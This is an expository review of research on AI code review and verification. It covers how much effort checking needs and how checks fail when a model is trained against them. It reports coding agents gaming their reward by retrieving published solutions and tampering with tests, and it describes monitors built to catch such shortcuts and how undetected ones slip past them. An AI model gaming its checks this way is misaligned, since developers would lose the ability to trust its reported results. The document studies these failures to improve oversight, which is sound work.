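If checking takes much less ability or effort than writing, then a model can usefully check work as good as its own, and people can keep up by putting a little effort into review. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested the question of effort by varying how many tokens a newer reviewer could use to look for serious faults that an earlier reviewer had reported and the code's authors had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of these faults even with a small fraction of the tokens the writer had used. Using more tokens mainly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

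However, recall fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people as the budget shrank. This may be because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, or because the faults a good coding agent leaves behind are harder to find. The test also contained only faults that someone had already found, so it probably makes checking look easier than it is.

The answer also depends on what a checker has to do. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had twelve current models review matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model. These models seem to spot faults in small modules easily, but can find it much harder to recognise that a module has none.

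*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), argues that checking work has become harder than doing it. It says that people rarely state everything they want, and often can't until they see a result that gets it wrong. Every check is therefore only a substitute for what they want, and a model in training learns to exploit the difference.

OpenAI's result and the Qwen Team's argument can both be right, because the first is about finding specific faults and the second is mostly about judging whether the whole job is right.

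A better test of the trend would repeat OpenAI's experiment with successive generations of models, using faults found by users or long audits instead of by an AI reviewer. It would also include correct changes, to count false alarms. If a reviewer with a fixed fraction of the writer's budget kept finding the same share of faults as both improved, checking would still have its advantage. If that share fell steadily, the result would support the Qwen Team's position.

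### When a check becomes the training target

A check can work well until developers train a model against it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) starts with a mild case. In a simulation, a checker scores 4,096 candidates, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Picking the highest-scoring candidate gives about half the improvement over a random choice that a perfect checker would give.

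Training can also make the work worse. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised against a fixed model of people's ratings. The model's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

More attempts at the same problem don't average out the checker's mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied an automatic checker of mathematical answers in a form of training that compares eight attempts at each problem. When the checker was wrong about one attempt, it tended to be wrong about the others too, so the eight attempts gave about as much information about its errors as 1.7 independent attempts would.

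The Qwen Team saw the effect in a coding agent that they trained on tasks from real pull requests, rewarding it for passing the tests. They had removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task did not need it, but the agent still retrieved the published solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average. Training that rewards passing tests will therefore tend to encourage retrieving solutions more than tampering with tests.

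They then added a monitor that recorded the agent's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. Periodically, an AI reviewer checked recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added any recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
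|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone looking only at the total pass rate would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor. Late in that agent's training, honest passes fell sharply even as it continued to pass the tests.

The gain is impressive, but the monitor that shaped the training also classified which passes were free of shortcuts. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't detect, passes that used it would appear in the table as successes. Even a pass without a shortcut can be wrong, because weak tests can accept wrong patches.

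The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, so the checks must keep changing, and somebody has to notice each new shortcut before it spreads. A different kind of check may last longer than a patched version of the old one. When the team trained models to build web pages using judges that looked at code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code. This did not happen with a judge that clicked through the running page.

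OpenAI responds by keeping its training checker separate from the reviewer it gives to users, but the separation is only partial when the agent and the reviewer are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to get around its own checks, and say there is no clean way to measure this directly. Instead, they track whether the reviewer remains as useful on the agent's code as on people's, and they think it has so far.

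A fixed check can also hold up better if it is very hard to fool. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used a program verifier as the reward and an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier. The success rate on held-out DafnyBench tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, which is encouraging for tasks that have a sound specification.

Whatever check developers train against, they can also audit a random sample of approved work and keep the results out of training. If the share of errors rises while the training score improves, the model is probably learning to satisfy the check instead of doing better work. As with hidden tests, developers end up training against the audits too if they keep adjusting the training until the audit results look good.

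Such an audit could also test the Qwen Team's conclusion. Developers would train one copy of a model against fixed checks and another against checks they updated during training. Auditors who knew nothing about either set of checks would then judge both copies' work. If the copy with fixed checks kept improving for as long as the other, developers could put less effort into changing checks and more into choosing good ones at the start.
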